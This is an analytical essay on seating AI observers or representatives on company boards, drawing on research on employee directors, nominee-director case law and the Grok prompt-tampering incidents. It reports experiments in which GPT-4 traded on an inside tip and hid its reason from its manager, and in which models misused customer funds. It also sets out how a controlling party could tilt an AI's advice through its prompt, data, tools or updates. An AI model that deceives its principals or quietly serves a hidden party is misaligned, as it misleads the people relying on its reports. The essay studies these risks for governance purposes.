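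A company that picks its own AI system has to find another way to press its board to listen. It could require the board to minute its replies to the system's objections, but that would work for an adviser without a seat too, so the case for a seat depends on what the system would learn by attending. None of the research on human observers measures this, but a board can easily test it. For a few meetings, it can ask the system for advice based on the papers alone, then give it a secure transcript of the discussion and ask again. If the second set of advice rarely adds anything important, the system does not need a seat.

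## Deciding whether to seat a representative: the evidence on employee directors

An employee director can vote, unlike an observer, and the workforce can choose someone else at the next election. If a seat by itself changes what a company does, employee directors should provide some of the clearest evidence. Several European countries have required or allowed them for decades, so economists have been able to compare companies that have them with similar companies that don't.

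### How Germany divides the seats

A German supervisory board chooses a company's top managers, sets their pay and approves the largest investments. Employees elect one third of the board in companies with more than 500 employees and half in companies with more than 2,000 (Jäger and Schoefer, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, 2026). Even with half the seats, employees don't have equal power, because the chair generally represents the shareholders and can break a tie.

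Suppose a board has 12 members and employees elect four of them. To win a vote, those four need the support of three of the eight shareholder representatives. On a board of 20 split evenly between the two sides, the employee representatives need the support of only one. On either board, they lose if the shareholder representatives all vote against them.

Mining, coal and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees are the exception, because their employees have held half the board seats since 1951 and their shareholders have no casting vote. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) traces this arrangement to the occupying powers, which wanted to limit the influence of industrialists with Nazi ties.

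Staff choose their directors by secret ballot. The works council, an elected body that represents employees in the workplace, organises the vote, and most of the winners also sit on the council. Most or all employee directors must work for the company, and unions offer them training. On the board they have the same rights as the other directors and owe their duty to the company, not to the people who elected them.

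### What a seat could change

The best-known argument against employee directors is that they would use their votes to turn the company's assets into pay. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that employees with a say in running a company would "eat it up" in this way. Investors would foresee this and stop putting money in. Economists call this the hold-up problem, because owners cannot easily take their money back once they have spent it on equipment.

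Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, express the idea as a formula. Owners will buy equipment only if it brings in at least

*c* + (*c* − *c′*) × *φ* ÷ (1 − *φ*)

where *c* is the purchase price, *c′* is the resale value and *φ* is the share of the gains that employees can bargain for afterwards. Take a machine that costs $100 million and would resell for $40 million. If employees can claim nothing, it needs to bring in $100 million. If they can claim a quarter of the gains, it needs to bring in $120 million, because they will take $20 million of the $80 million above the resale value. Owners would turn down a machine worth $110 million, and everyone would be poorer.

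Other economists expect employee directors to improve information and trust. Employees know about problems that managers have not noticed or would rather not report. They may also accept bad news more readily from a colleague who has seen the accounts. Companies often make vague promises of promotion to get staff to learn skills that are useless elsewhere, and staff may be more likely to believe those promises if one of them sits on the board. Most German supervisory board votes are reportedly unanimous, so any influence employee directors have is probably exerted largely before the vote.

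### German companies founded around August 1994

Until 1994, German stock corporations of almost any size had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board. A reform ended this requirement for companies incorporated on or after 10 August 1994, unless they grew past 500 employees. Older companies had to keep their employee directors, under a last-minute compromise between the governing parties and the opposition. Two similar companies incorporated a few months apart could therefore differ permanently in whether employees had seats on their boards.

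Jäger and colleagues compared 229 stock corporations founded within two years of the cut-off. They also examined more than 12,000 limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, to see whether companies founded earlier differed for some other reason. Among listed companies with fewer than 500 employees, the reform clearly reduced employee representation on boards, with employees holding 29% of the seats in the older group and about 3% in the younger one.

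Employee directors had no detectable effect on pay. After adjusting for differences between workers, the estimated gain in pay ranged from 0.4% to 2.3%. None of the estimates was distinguishable from zero, and the more precise comparisons ruled out a gain of more than about 4%. Pay was also no more closely tied to the company's success. Companies with 10% more value added per worker paid only about 0.7% more, whether or not they had employee directors.

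The predicted fall in investment did not appear either. Companies with employee directors had more fixed assets per worker, though the estimates were imprecise and their statistical significance depended on the method. In an earlier version of the research, from November 2019, Jäger and colleagues used a larger sample of company accounts and reported that employee directors raised the stock of fixed capital by 40 to 50% and reduced outsourcing. In the revised version of August 2020, the outsourcing effect was close to zero, so the study no longer supports the claim that employee directors keep work in-house.

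The 2019 version also found that boards with employee directors had many more women and fewer members with aristocratic titles. The reform thus had a much clearer effect on board membership than on company behavior.

Founders did not delay incorporation to escape the requirement, which Jäger and Schoefer treat as a sign that employee directors do owners little harm. This is weak evidence, because politicians agreed on the compromise only in late May 1994 and few founders could have foreseen it. The study also provides little evidence about large companies, because fewer than 7% of the stock corporations founded after the reform reached 500 employees. Finally, the data do not include dividends, so shareholders might have lost out in ways the researchers could not see.

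### Finland: a voice, usually without a vote

Finland gave employees a weaker right in 1991. In companies with at least 150 employees, staff and management could negotiate any form of representation. If they failed to agree, employees could claim a fifth of the seats on a body the company chose, such as the board or the management team. Many companies put employees on the management team, where fewer than 2% of the representatives could vote.

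*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies that had more than 150 employees in 1988 with those that had fewer, before and after the law. Labour productivity rose by about 7% in the companies the law covered, although the margin of error included a gain of less than 1%. The rate at which employees left involuntarily for unemployment or other non-work fell by about two percentage points, or 14%. Employees were no less likely to quit, took the same amount of sick leave and earned slightly more.

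The timing may explain part of this. Finland was entering a deep recession in which unemployment rose from 3.5% to about 16.5%, so there were many more layoffs to prevent than in a normal year. In a 1992 survey, several respondents mentioned working with management to save jobs.

Employee representatives report little influence over major company decisions. Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 of them in 2020, with a response rate of 20%. Between a quarter and 40% thought they could influence cooperation with management, working conditions or staff wellbeing. Fewer than 20% thought they could influence wages, and almost none thought they could influence strategy, outsourcing or investment. One said in an interview that "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided."

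If these representatives had little say in decisions, the gains most likely came from shared information. Managers may have learned about problems earlier, and employees may have accepted shorter hours or other sacrifices when they could see that the company was in trouble. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, but neither requires the representative to have a vote.

### Norway: a lesson about comparing companies

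In Norway, employees can claim board seats once a company has 30 staff. Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) followed about 1.5 million workers from 2004 to 2014 for *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* At first sight, workers seem to benefit from these seats. Those who moved to a company with employee directors gained 4% in pay compared with former colleagues who moved between companies without them, and those who moved the other way lost 3%. Wages also fell less when a company did badly. When value added fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.9% at companies without employee directors and by 0.2% at companies with them.

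But companies with employee directors also tend to be larger and more unionised, and such companies pay better and protect wages anyway. Once the researchers accounted for size and union membership, the advantage disappeared. Companies just large enough for employees to claim a seat were much more likely to have an employee director than those just below the threshold, yet they paid no more. Pay also did not change noticeably in the years after a company added its first employee director.

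The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. A company that gives an AI system a board seat may already have better data, more money and more curious directors than its rivals. If it then outperforms them, those advantages may be the reason, rather than the AI system.

### The wider record and an older finding of a large cost

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed research on individual companies and concluded that codetermination has no effect or small positive effects on both workers and companies. They also looked at whole economies, because a law could change pay or productivity even at companies it did not cover. Across ten major European reforms since 1960, they found that countries that introduced codetermination did not diverge from similar countries in wage growth, productivity growth or the share of income going to workers. Ten reforms are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

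By contrast, Gorton and Schmid (2000), in an older study called *Class Struggle inside the Firm*, found that in the 1990s the stock market valued German companies where employees held half the board seats 26% lower than those where employees held one third. They suggested that employee directors might steer the company towards protecting jobs and income instead of raising the share price.

Only companies with more than 2,000 employees have to give workers half the seats, so the comparison is also between larger and smaller companies. Gorton and Schmid tried to correct for size, but large companies differ from small ones in ways that are hard to measure. A company can also cross that threshold by hiring or cutting staff. The 1994 reform avoids both problems because a company's founding date never changes and has no obvious connection with its size.

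That makes the later study more trustworthy on whether a small company does better or worse when employees hold a third of its board seats than when they hold none. It doesn't refute Gorton and Schmid, who asked what happens when employees' share of the seats in a large company rises from a third to a half. The 26% may be too high, but the evidence from the 1994 reform isn't a reason for a shareholder in a large German company to dismiss it.

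### Too little power, or cooperation already?

The simplest explanation for such small effects is that employee directors can nearly always be outvoted. Some economists argue that a minority gets its way only on matters the majority does not care much about, and shareholders care about wages. In the coal and steel industries, where employees got as many board seats as shareholders in 1951, one early study found a 6% rise in average wages. That fits the idea that employee directors have more effect when they have more votes, but the study used wages for whole industries, and Gorton and Schmid describe the increase as occurring in steel but not in coal mining.

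A second explanation is that managers in these countries already listened to their staff. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer cite surveys in which workers at companies without codetermination took part informally in major decisions almost as much as elected representatives did at companies with it. If so, a formal seat would add little, though it might add more in countries like the United States, where relations between managers and unions are more hostile.

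Industrial relations are far more combative in France than in Germany or Finland. Yet according to Jäger and Schoefer, recent research on large French companies that had to add employee directors from 2015 found much the same results. This is evidence against cooperation as the main explanation, although one country is not enough to settle the question.

Strong unions and industry-wide pay deals may also leave little for employee directors to win. But the German study found no larger effect on wages in industries where fewer companies had such deals, so this explanation looks weaker than the other two.

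Overall, the research gives little support to the claim that a board seat by itself changes decisions, but it does not prove that employee directors have no effect. They might save one factory and fail to save another, and neither outcome would show up in average wages. The Finnish results suggest that regular contact between staff and managers can matter, but most of that contact required no vote and some required no board seat.

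### What an AI representative would lack

An employee director gets a mandate from colleagues, hears about problems from them and can lose the seat by losing their support. An AI system used to speak for people outside the boardroom has none of this unless the company arranges it. Somebody also has to write its brief, which states whose interests it should press and how far. If managers write the brief, directors may mistake the managers' views, which they already hear, for those of the workforce.

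The case for an AI representative for employees is weak, because employees can speak for themselves. An AI system would be more useful helping a human they have elected. In the 1992 Finnish survey, some representatives complained that they lacked business training. A tool that explained the financing of a merger could keep an employee director from agreeing to it without understanding it.

An AI system could also gather concerns from people who would never approach a director. Harju and colleagues cite field experiments in Indian garment factories and Chinese manufacturing, where methods such as anonymous surveys increased job satisfaction and reduced quitting. The Finnish representatives had no clear effect on quitting, but the countries are too different to compare fairly. In Germany, works councils have a say in introducing technology that monitors employees' productivity, so a company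 would be wise to involve the council before a system starts analysing staff messages.

Customers are harder to represent, because they rarely form a group that could elect a representative and often want different things. A bank's savers want higher interest rates and its borrowers want lower ones. An AI system told to "speak for customers" would have to favour one side or find a compromise, and relying on complaints data would tilt it towards the customers who complain most. A consumer organisation could write the system's instructions and question it about its advice. This would at least give customers an advocate independent of the bank.

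Nature cannot correct its representative at all. For example, a hydroelectric dam may reduce carbon emissions but wipe out a river's salmon. An AI system representing nature could not determine from better data on the salmon how large a cut in emissions would justify losing them. Its judgment would depend on its brief or its training, and a climate charity would write a very different brief from an angling club.

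When an AI represents future people, whoever picks the discount rate in its brief can decide the outcome, leaving the AI to speak for those people in name only. Companies usually discount future costs, which means treating them as smaller the later they fall. Suppose a mine will cost $50 million to clean up in 50 years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the clean-up counts as about $4.4 million today. At 1%, it counts as about $30 million. If the mine's expected profit before the clean-up is $15 million, it would look worthwhile at 5% and loss-making at 1%.

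| Group | Who could write the brief | Who could object to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Their elected representatives | Employees themselves |
| Customers | A consumer organisation | Customers and the organisation |
| Nature | Conservation bodies and scientists | The same bodies and people living nearby |
| Future people | A public body or a panel of citizens | People alive today, on their behalf |

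For the last two groups, a board would learn more from a range of answers than from one confident answer. It could ask the system to show how its advice changes under several discount rates, or under briefs from two organisations that disagree. If the mine loses money at every plausible rate, the board knows that this result doesn't depend on which of those rates it uses. If the answer changes between 2% and 3%, the directors have to choose and explain their choice, and should not claim that future generations made it for them.

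### Whether the group would accept it

Workers have often distrusted even human representatives on boards. In 1919 a committee of Norway's labour movement opposed board seats, partly because the representative would become "morally responsible" for the company's management with little chance to influence it. German labour groups fought some early codetermination laws as poor compromises, and 100,000 people demonstrated outside parliament over the 1920 law. Workers would have more reason to distrust an AI representative, since none of them would have elected it.

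A company can find out whether employees or customers accept an AI representative by asking them before the appointment and again after a year. It should show them the brief and a summary of the advice, and agree in advance to withdraw the system if they reject it. Nature and future people can never give or refuse consent, so the company should describe the system as an analyst of their interests rather than their representative.

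Most proposals for stronger representation still involve people. Two American bills from 2018 would have let employees elect some of the directors of large companies, a third under one bill and 40% under the other. Packin and Alon-Beck's "impact observer" comes close to speaking for future people, but it would have no vote. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer discuss a more radical idea, which would require major decisions to pass two bodies, one elected by shareholders and one by workers. This would give workers a veto, which is much more power than a minority of seats provides.

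The Netherlands has a milder arrangement that a board could adapt. Dutch works councils have the right to advise on major strategic decisions, and a council whose advice the company ignores can appeal to a court in Amsterdam. The court usually overturns only obviously negligent decisions, but managers know they may have to explain themselves to a judge. A company could give a consumer group or works council the right to demand an independent review when the board rejects a serious warning from the AI. The human organisation would decide whether to pursue the warning, and the AI could issue it without a board seat.

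## Settling whom the AI serves: lessons from nominee directors

A company that lets a shareholder supply an AI observer must decide whether the system works for the company or for the shareholder. Courts have faced the same question for decades with nominee directors. An appointor, such as a large shareholder or a lender, chooses these directors and can usually replace them, but they owe the company the same duties as any other director.

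*The Nominee Director's Tangled Lot* (Koh, 2007) quotes a New Zealand judge who thought most directors employed by their appointor would follow the maxim "He who pays the piper, calls the tune." In *Representatives and Fiduciary Responsibilities*, Austin (1995) suspects that nominees seldom have to choose openly between the company and the appointor. He expects the larger effect to be psychological, since directors behave differently at routine meetings if they think they are there for the appointor.

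### How far a nominee may favour the appointor

The best-known British case is Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v Meyer (1959). In 1946 the society wanted to make rayon cloth, which required a licence, so it formed a subsidiary with two men who had the skills and contacts to get one. The society held 4,000 shares and the two men held 3,900. Three of the subsidiary's five directors were also directors of the society. In 1951 the society tried to buy the men out cheaply. They refused, and the society later moved the rayon business into one of its own departments and let the subsidiary run out of work.

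The three nominees knew about this and did nothing. In the House of Lords, Lord Denning said that the conflict of interests had put them in an "impossible position", but that they were wrong to put the society first and should at least have protested. The court ordered the society to buy the two men's shares for £14,625, based on what the shares would have been worth without the mistreatment. Koh points out that the men were suing the society as oppressed shareholders, not the nominees for breach of duty, and she thinks later courts have read too much into Denning's remarks.

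The Court of Appeal gave a more practical rule in Hawkes v Cuddy (2009). Two Welsh rugby clubs, Neath and Swansea, each owned half of the company that ran a new regional team, the Ospreys, and each nominated one of its two directors. Neath's co-owner complained that Neath's nominee, Cuddy, had failed to stand up for Neath. According to Maitland Chambers' *In the matter of Neath Rugby Ltd v Neath-Swansea Ospreys Ltd*, the court held that Cuddy had to do what he thought best for the Ospreys company, and that his nomination did not by itself give him any duty to Neath. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2009) quotes the judge's explanation that a nominee may take the appointor's interests into account if the final decision is one the nominee genuinely considers best for the company.

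The nominee must also exercise independent judgment under section 173 of the Companies Act 2006. This duty has two exceptions. Directors may follow an agreement the company has made that restricts their future choices, and they may act as the company's constitution authorises. A nominee's private promise to obey the appointor is not covered by either exception.

CMS's *Lessons for nominee directors and their appointing shareholders* describes a case from the Bahamas in which an investment fund's only director, a Mr Taylor, earned $2,500 a year and did whatever the Conticorp group told him. On its instructions, the fund exchanged assets with a face value of more than $190 million for securities that turned out to be worthless. In 2015 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for some Commonwealth countries, held that Taylor had breached his duties. It also held Conticorp and the people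 behind it liable for dishonestly assisting him, and ordered them to pay about $192 million plus $382 million in interest.

Appointors that leave their nominees alone are much safer from liability. In the Privy Council's *Kuwait Asia Bank EC v National Mutual Life Nominees Ltd* (1990), a bank with a 40% stake in a New Zealand deposit-taking company had put two of its employees on the five-member board. The company failed, and the trustee for its depositors sued the directors and the bank for negligence. The Privy Council held that the bank was not liable for its nominees' negligence, because as directors they were working for the company and had to ignore the bank's wishes. Stevens (2019), in *Kuwait Asia Bank EC v National Mutual Life Nominees Ltd revisited*, defends this approach, arguing that a corporate shareholder that cannot itself be a director must appoint a person. The Privy Council's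 reasoning would be hard to extend to a shareholder that runs an AI observer, since the system cannot ignore the wishes of whoever writes its instructions.

Australian and New Zealand judges have sometimes let shareholders narrow a nominee's duty by agreement. In Levin v Clark (1962), a man bought a company on credit and pledged the shares as security. Two directors linked to the seller stayed on, with powers they could use only if the buyer defaulted. When he did, they used those powers to protect the seller. The judge allowed it because the shareholders had agreed to the arrangement. Austin argues that such an agreement does not let directors wreck the company at the expense of a minority, which distinguishes Levin from Meyer. The agreement also needs every shareholder's consent, so a 40% shareholder cannot relax the duty without the other 60%.

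### Why abstaining from the vote is not enough

Delaware's leading case on divided loyalty, Weinberger v UOP (1983), centered on a study that two UOP directors wrote for the company's majority shareholder rather than for UOP. The shareholder, The Signal Companies, owned 50.5% of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. The two directors, who were also Signal executives, used UOP's information to work out what Signal could afford, and concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. Signal's return would be 15.7% at $21 and 15.5% at $24, so the higher price would hardly have hurt Signal, but it would have brought the other shareholders about $17 million more. Signal offered $21, and nobody showed the study to UOP's outside directors.

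Signal's representatives on the UOP board abstained when the board approved the deal, although the minutes recorded that they would have voted yes. The Delaware Supreme Court still found the process unfair. It held that a director who serves two companies owes each of them undiluted loyalty, and suggested that UOP could have used a committee of outside directors to negotiate at arm's length. To be safe, a conflicted director has to stay out of the matter entirely.

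In re Trados (2013) dealt with a different problem, opposing interests among groups within "the company." Venture capital funds held preferred shares in Trados, a translation software firm, and were entitled to $57.9 million before ordinary shareholders received anything. The board, which included the funds' nominees, sold the firm for $60 million. Managers got $7.8 million under a bonus plan, the funds got $52.2 million, and the ordinary shareholders got nothing.

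To see why the funds' nominees had a conflict, suppose a firm can sell itself today for $60 million, of which the first $58 million goes to its funds. If it carries on, it has an even chance of being worth $120 million or $10 million. Carrying on is worth $65 million on average, $5 million more than selling. But it would raise the ordinary shareholders' average share from $2 million to $31 million and cut the funds' from $58 million to $34 million, so a fund's nominee has good reason to prefer the sale.

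The Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors should generally favour the ordinary shareholders when the two groups' interests diverge like this. It found that six of Trados's seven directors had conflicts of interest and that they had not dealt fairly with the ordinary shareholders. The directors still won because the evidence showed the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale, which made the price fair, but their bad process had exposed them to years of litigation.

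Delaware has since made it easier to protect such deals. Under a 2025 statute, a company can protect most transactions with a controlling shareholder with informed approval from either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. A deal that takes a listed company private, as Signal's did, needs both approvals.

### What a nominee may pass back

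English and Delaware law differ most on information. In the English tradition, a nominee needs the company's permission to share its confidential information with the appointor. Hassan and Abd. Ghadas (2017), writing on Malaysian law, note that directors must keep company information confidential and that nominees have the same duties as other directors. Austin finds the general principles plain but says it is surprisingly unclear whether a nominee may pass information to the appointor. He adds that a contract may restrict such sharing, expressly or by implication. He contrasts two Australian cases about access to papers. In one, the court supported an employee-elected director of a broadcaster who wanted to examine the broadcaster's legal fees. In the other, the court refused to help a union's representative on a fire service board, who would not promise to keep the board's legal advice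 from the union when the two were about to face each other in court. The judge in that case said a board member is not a "listening post" for the group that elected him.

Delaware presumes the opposite. Since 1992, its courts have recognised an implicit expectation that a director who represents an investor can share information with that investor. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) concerned Jason Kalisman, a Morgans Hotel Group director affiliated with a large shareholder that planned to nominate rival candidates for the board. According to Mondaq's *Corporation can't share privileged materials with some directors but not all*, he learned of the company's financial restructuring plan on the eve of the meeting at which it was approved, and he cast the only vote against it.

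Kalisman sued and asked to see the board's legal advice. The court largely sided with him, holding that a director's right to information is "essentially unfettered in nature", as Wachtell Lipton reported. It added that a shareholder is "generally entitled to the same information as the director" understood to represent it. *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013) calls this hard to reconcile with a 1993 Delaware decision.

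A board can limit a director's access to information by openly setting up a committee with its own lawyers, or by withholding papers from a director with a proven improper purpose, as Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains When Directors May Shield Other Directors* notes. In a later case about a director connected to the investor Carl Icahn, the court held that his appointment alone did not entitle him to share privileged papers, and that he had agreed to a company code of conduct that weighed against sharing them (Taft's *Recent Restatement on Scope of Director Sharing of Company Information*).

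| Question | England | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| May a nominee weigh the appointor's interests? | Yes, if the nominee genuinely thinks the decision is best for the company | Yes, but a second loyalty never dilutes the duty to the company |
| What should happen when the company deals with the appointor? | The nominee declares the interest and, under the standard articles for private companies, normally cannot vote | The nominee stays out completely, or independent directors negotiate the deal |
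| May the nominee pass information back? | Only with the company's permission | Generally yes, unless an agreement or an open conflict prevents it |
| Can the shareholders relax the duty? | Within limits, through the constitution or unanimous consent | The company can give up specified business opportunities but cannot excuse directors from damages for disloyalty |

### The $200 million purchase

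If the 40% shareholder in the invented example had sent one of its executives to the board, the other directors would expect that person to declare the connection and leave before they discussed the purchase. An AI observer has no vote, but it could still do the kind of harm that Signal's directors did. They had used one company's information for the other's benefit before they abstained, so abstaining did not protect them.

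To stand aside, the system must therefore have no access to the discussion of the deal or the papers on it. The directors should also stop using it to summarise those papers, because a summary can shape their view of the price as much as a speech can. If the shareholder's deal team uses the same system, the board should assume that the system is working for both sides.

Suppose the board is privately willing to pay up to $190 million but could have settled at $170 million. If its limit leaks and the seller holds out for it, the company pays $20 million more. The seller owns 40% of the company, so it bears $8 million of that increase and gains $12 million at the other shareholders' expense. Under Delaware's presumption about shared information, a board that says nothing about confidentiality may find it hard to complain about the leak.

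Excluding an AI observer is legally simpler than excluding a nominee director. In the New Zealand case Berlei Hestia v Fernyhough (1980), the court stopped directors from shutting out the nominees of a 40% shareholder that had become a competitor, because directors need information to do their job. Another New Zealand judge let two nominees take part in discussions of a takeover bid although they were also directors of the bidder, refusing to assume that they would misuse what they heard. An AI observer is not a director, so it has no such right of access and the board need not trust it in the same way. Its access depends on the terms of its seat, which should say when it has to withdraw.

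The board also cannot rely on the system to declare the conflict. An executive knows who pays his or her salary, but an AI system may be unable to identify its builder or a company in the papers that its builder owns. The shareholder should have to disclose the connection, and the chair should decide whether the system leaves.

Removing the system from every discussion would be excessive. On most matters, such as cutting waste or hiring a better finance director, the shareholder gains when the company does. The conflict is serious when the company buys from the shareholder, sells to it, competes with it, sues it or issues new shares that would reduce its stake. It is also serious when the board decides whether to keep the AI observer.

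Losing the system's analysis on a $200 million decision is a disadvantage, but the board can pay for an independent valuation or use another AI system. The shareholder can still submit its own system's valuation, labelled as the seller's.

### An instruction to serve the company alone

The shareholder might offer to add a line to the AI model's system prompt (its standing instructions) telling it to act only in the company's interests, but that may not solve the problem. Every human nominee already has that duty by law, and the three in Meyer still let the subsidiary fail.

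Such an instruction would not correct a mistake that the system cannot detect. Austin discusses an Australian case from the 1960s in which the newspaper group Fairfax had appointed directors to a radio station's board who were ready to follow its wishes without much analysis. The judge did not condemn them, because there was no evidence that they doubted that what suited Fairfax also suited the station. An AI observer working from the seller's optimistic forecasts could likewise value the business at $200 million without recognizing the error. The other shareholders would then lose $30 million even though the AI had followed its instructions.

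The instruction also leaves open what "the company" means. In the example of the firm that could sell for $60 million, a system might aim for the highest total value, the safest outcome or the best result for the ordinary shareholders. Someone has to choose among these aims, and a shareholder that writes the prompt can pick the one that favours it.

Above all, a human nominee can refuse an order. CMS advises nominees to do what is best for the company even if they lose the appointment as a result. An AI model may decline some requests, but it cannot resign or warn the other directors that someone rewrote its instructions. As long as the shareholder controls those instructions, the system is more like Mr Taylor than Cuddy.

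The line is still worth including because it gives the directors a standard for judging the system's answers. But how the board treats the system has to depend on who controls it. If independent directors take over its instructions and data, they can reasonably treat it as the company's adviser. They should treat it as the shareholder's advocate if the shareholder keeps control, and an advocate can also be useful. The worst arrangement is for the shareholder to control the system while the board believes it is neutral.

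### Fiduciary duty as a standard for AI models

Some researchers have hoped that AI models could learn loyalty from the law. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, starts from the difficulty of writing complete instructions. He imagines a woman who tells an AI adviser to maximise her wealth at retirement, and it takes enormous risks. She tells the next version to maximise her chance of having a comfortable minimum, and it buys assets that look valuable but that she cannot sell when she needs the money. Nay suggests telling the system to serve as her fiduciary instead of adding a rule for every failure. Judges have applied that standard to a wide range of conduct, and a model can learn from their decisions.

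To test whether models understood the standard, Nay built thousands of questions from American court opinions. OpenAI's newest model at the time answered 78% correctly, its predecessor 73%, and a GPT-3 model from 2020 27%, which was worse than guessing. Nay expected understanding to keep improving as models did. Those systems are now several generations old, so the scores matter mainly as an early sign of that trend.

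Later experiments looked at what models do when loyalty could mean losing money. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio for a struggling firm. When it received an inside tip about a merger, it usually traded on the tip, despite knowing that management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the real reason from its manager. Biancotti and colleagues (2024), in *Chat Bankman-Fried*, had several models play the head of a financial firm that could misuse customers' money to pay its debts. Some were much more willing to do this than others, and their willingness changed with the expected profit and the regulations described in the prompt. Newer models may behave better, but both experiments show that a model's knowledge of a rule is poor evidence that it will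 follow it.

Nay's test is also easier than a director's job because lawyers have spent months finding the facts that matter by the time a judge writes an opinion. UOP's outside directors had no such help and did not know that Signal's study existed. An AI observer in their position would have to notice that information was missing.

Even a model that passed every test would not owe anyone a duty. A law professor marking an exam on directors' duties can spot each breach without becoming a fiduciary of the companies in the questions. Someone owes a duty when another person can enforce it, for example by making them pay compensation or hand over a profit. UOP's minority shareholders could sue Signal, and the Bahamian fund could recover money from Conticorp. If the AI observer's valuation costs the other shareholders $30 million, they cannot recover any of it from the software. The shareholder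 that supplies the software has money and can be sued, so the nearest substitute is a binding promise from that shareholder that the software will not favour the shareholder's interests over the company's.

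## Controlling who configures the AI

Other directors have little reason to trust a shareholder's promise that its AI observer will not favour it if they cannot check how the system arrives at its advice. They first have to identify who sets the system's instructions, data, tools and updates. Several parties usually share this control. For BoardNavigator, the product behind IHC's first AI observer, OpenAI trained the underlying model, Microsoft hosted it, G42 wrote the software around it, and each customer supplied its own data. Any of them could change the advice without the others noticing.

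### Six ways to tilt a recommendation

In the invented example, a 40% shareholder wants $200 million for a business worth $150 million. Each change in the table could push the AI observer towards recommending the purchase, and none of them adds a false statement to the advice.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | A small change that helps the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | The developer, such as OpenAI or Google | The training examples contain more praise of acquisitions than criticism |
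| System prompt | The product's supplier, and anyone at the company or the shareholder with editing rights | "Use the seller's forecasts where they are available" |
| Searchable documents | The managers or the shareholder who supply the files | The files cover the three best years but leave out a large customer's warning that it may leave |
| Tools | The supplier or the company's IT staff | The valuation calculator assumes growth of 3% a year instead of 2% |
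| Questions | The chair, the company secretary or the managers proposing the deal | "How can we make this purchase succeed?" replaces "Should we buy this business?" |
| Updates | The developer and the supplier | A new version gives a single valuation where the old one gave a range |

Small changes in assumptions can change a valuation substantially. One standard method divides next year's cash flow by the difference between the yearly return investors require and the cash flow's growth rate. Suppose the business will produce $12 million in cash next year. If investors require 10% and growth is 2%, it is worth $12 million ÷ 0.08, or $150 million. If they require 9% and growth is 3%, it is worth $12 million ÷ 0.06, or $200 million. Either pair of assumptions would look reasonable in a board paper, so whoever picks the calculator's default settings could make the asking price look fair.

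Managers can also bias the advice without reconfiguring the system, because language models do not give the same answer every time. If an AI system recommends a certain deal half the time, a manager who runs it five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one recommendation in favor. The manager can put that answer in the board papers and leave out the others.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

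Elon Musk's company xAI has had trouble controlling even its own system prompt. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of its chatbot, Grok, to make it give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions.

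xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but the process "was circumvented in this incident", the company said in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised further checks on its employees and began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could comment on each change. xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February too, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). A rule that someone must approve changes is not enough if one person can still edit the live prompt.

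The change in May also seems to have affected Grok's answers on another subject, the Holocaust. Grok's reply to a user cast doubt on the accepted figure of six million Jewish deaths, and xAI attributed this to the same change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. A board that alters one instruction should therefore retest the system on subjects the instruction does not mention.

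Users noticed the South African claims because they were out of place. Directors would find it much harder to notice an instruction to prefer the seller's forecasts, because it would affect only a few valuations and those would still look normal. One change to Grok made it leave information out. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, cite a statement by xAI's head of engineering that the altered prompt made Grok refuse queries that turned up sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

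Authorised changes can also slant answers. In July 2025 xAI itself told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and users accused the chatbot of leaning right, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. Better security would not have prevented this, because the people in charge of the prompt wanted the change.

### Mubadala's Maia

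The closest real case to the invented shareholder is Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi state investor, which manages about $330 billion. In December 2024 its chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, said that an AI member would join the fund's investment committee in January 2025. It would be a "consultative co-pilot that has the Mubadala DNA" and would not take part in decisions "for the time being", as Kamel (2024) reported in *Mubadala to have an AI member on its investment committee in 2025*.

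Al Mubarak later described Maia as the fund's proprietary platform in Entrepreneur Middle East's *UAE Accelerates AI Strategy with Major Economic Ramifications*. The committee also had "digital twins" that imitated its members' reasoning and questions, and the fund was building an agent to argue the contrary view. The contrarian agent is probably more useful than the twins, since a copy of a member's reasoning is likely to share that member's blind spots.

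By April 2026 Mubadala had gone further and pressed the companies it had invested in to deploy Maia as a board-level "observer", according to the Financial Times' *Should your board appoint a bot?*. None of these reports names a company that has deployed Maia in this way or describes any slanted advice from it.

Maia is supposed to reflect how Mubadala thinks when it serves on the fund's investment committee, but the same quality is a risk on the board of a company with other shareholders. For example, the fund might want a large dividend this year while the other owners would rather build a second factory. A system that has learned from the fund's past decisions could favour the dividend without anyone telling it to. A human nominee of Mubadala would at least owe a duty to the company. If Mubadala owns all the shares, the concern mostly disappears because there are no other shareholders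 to harm.

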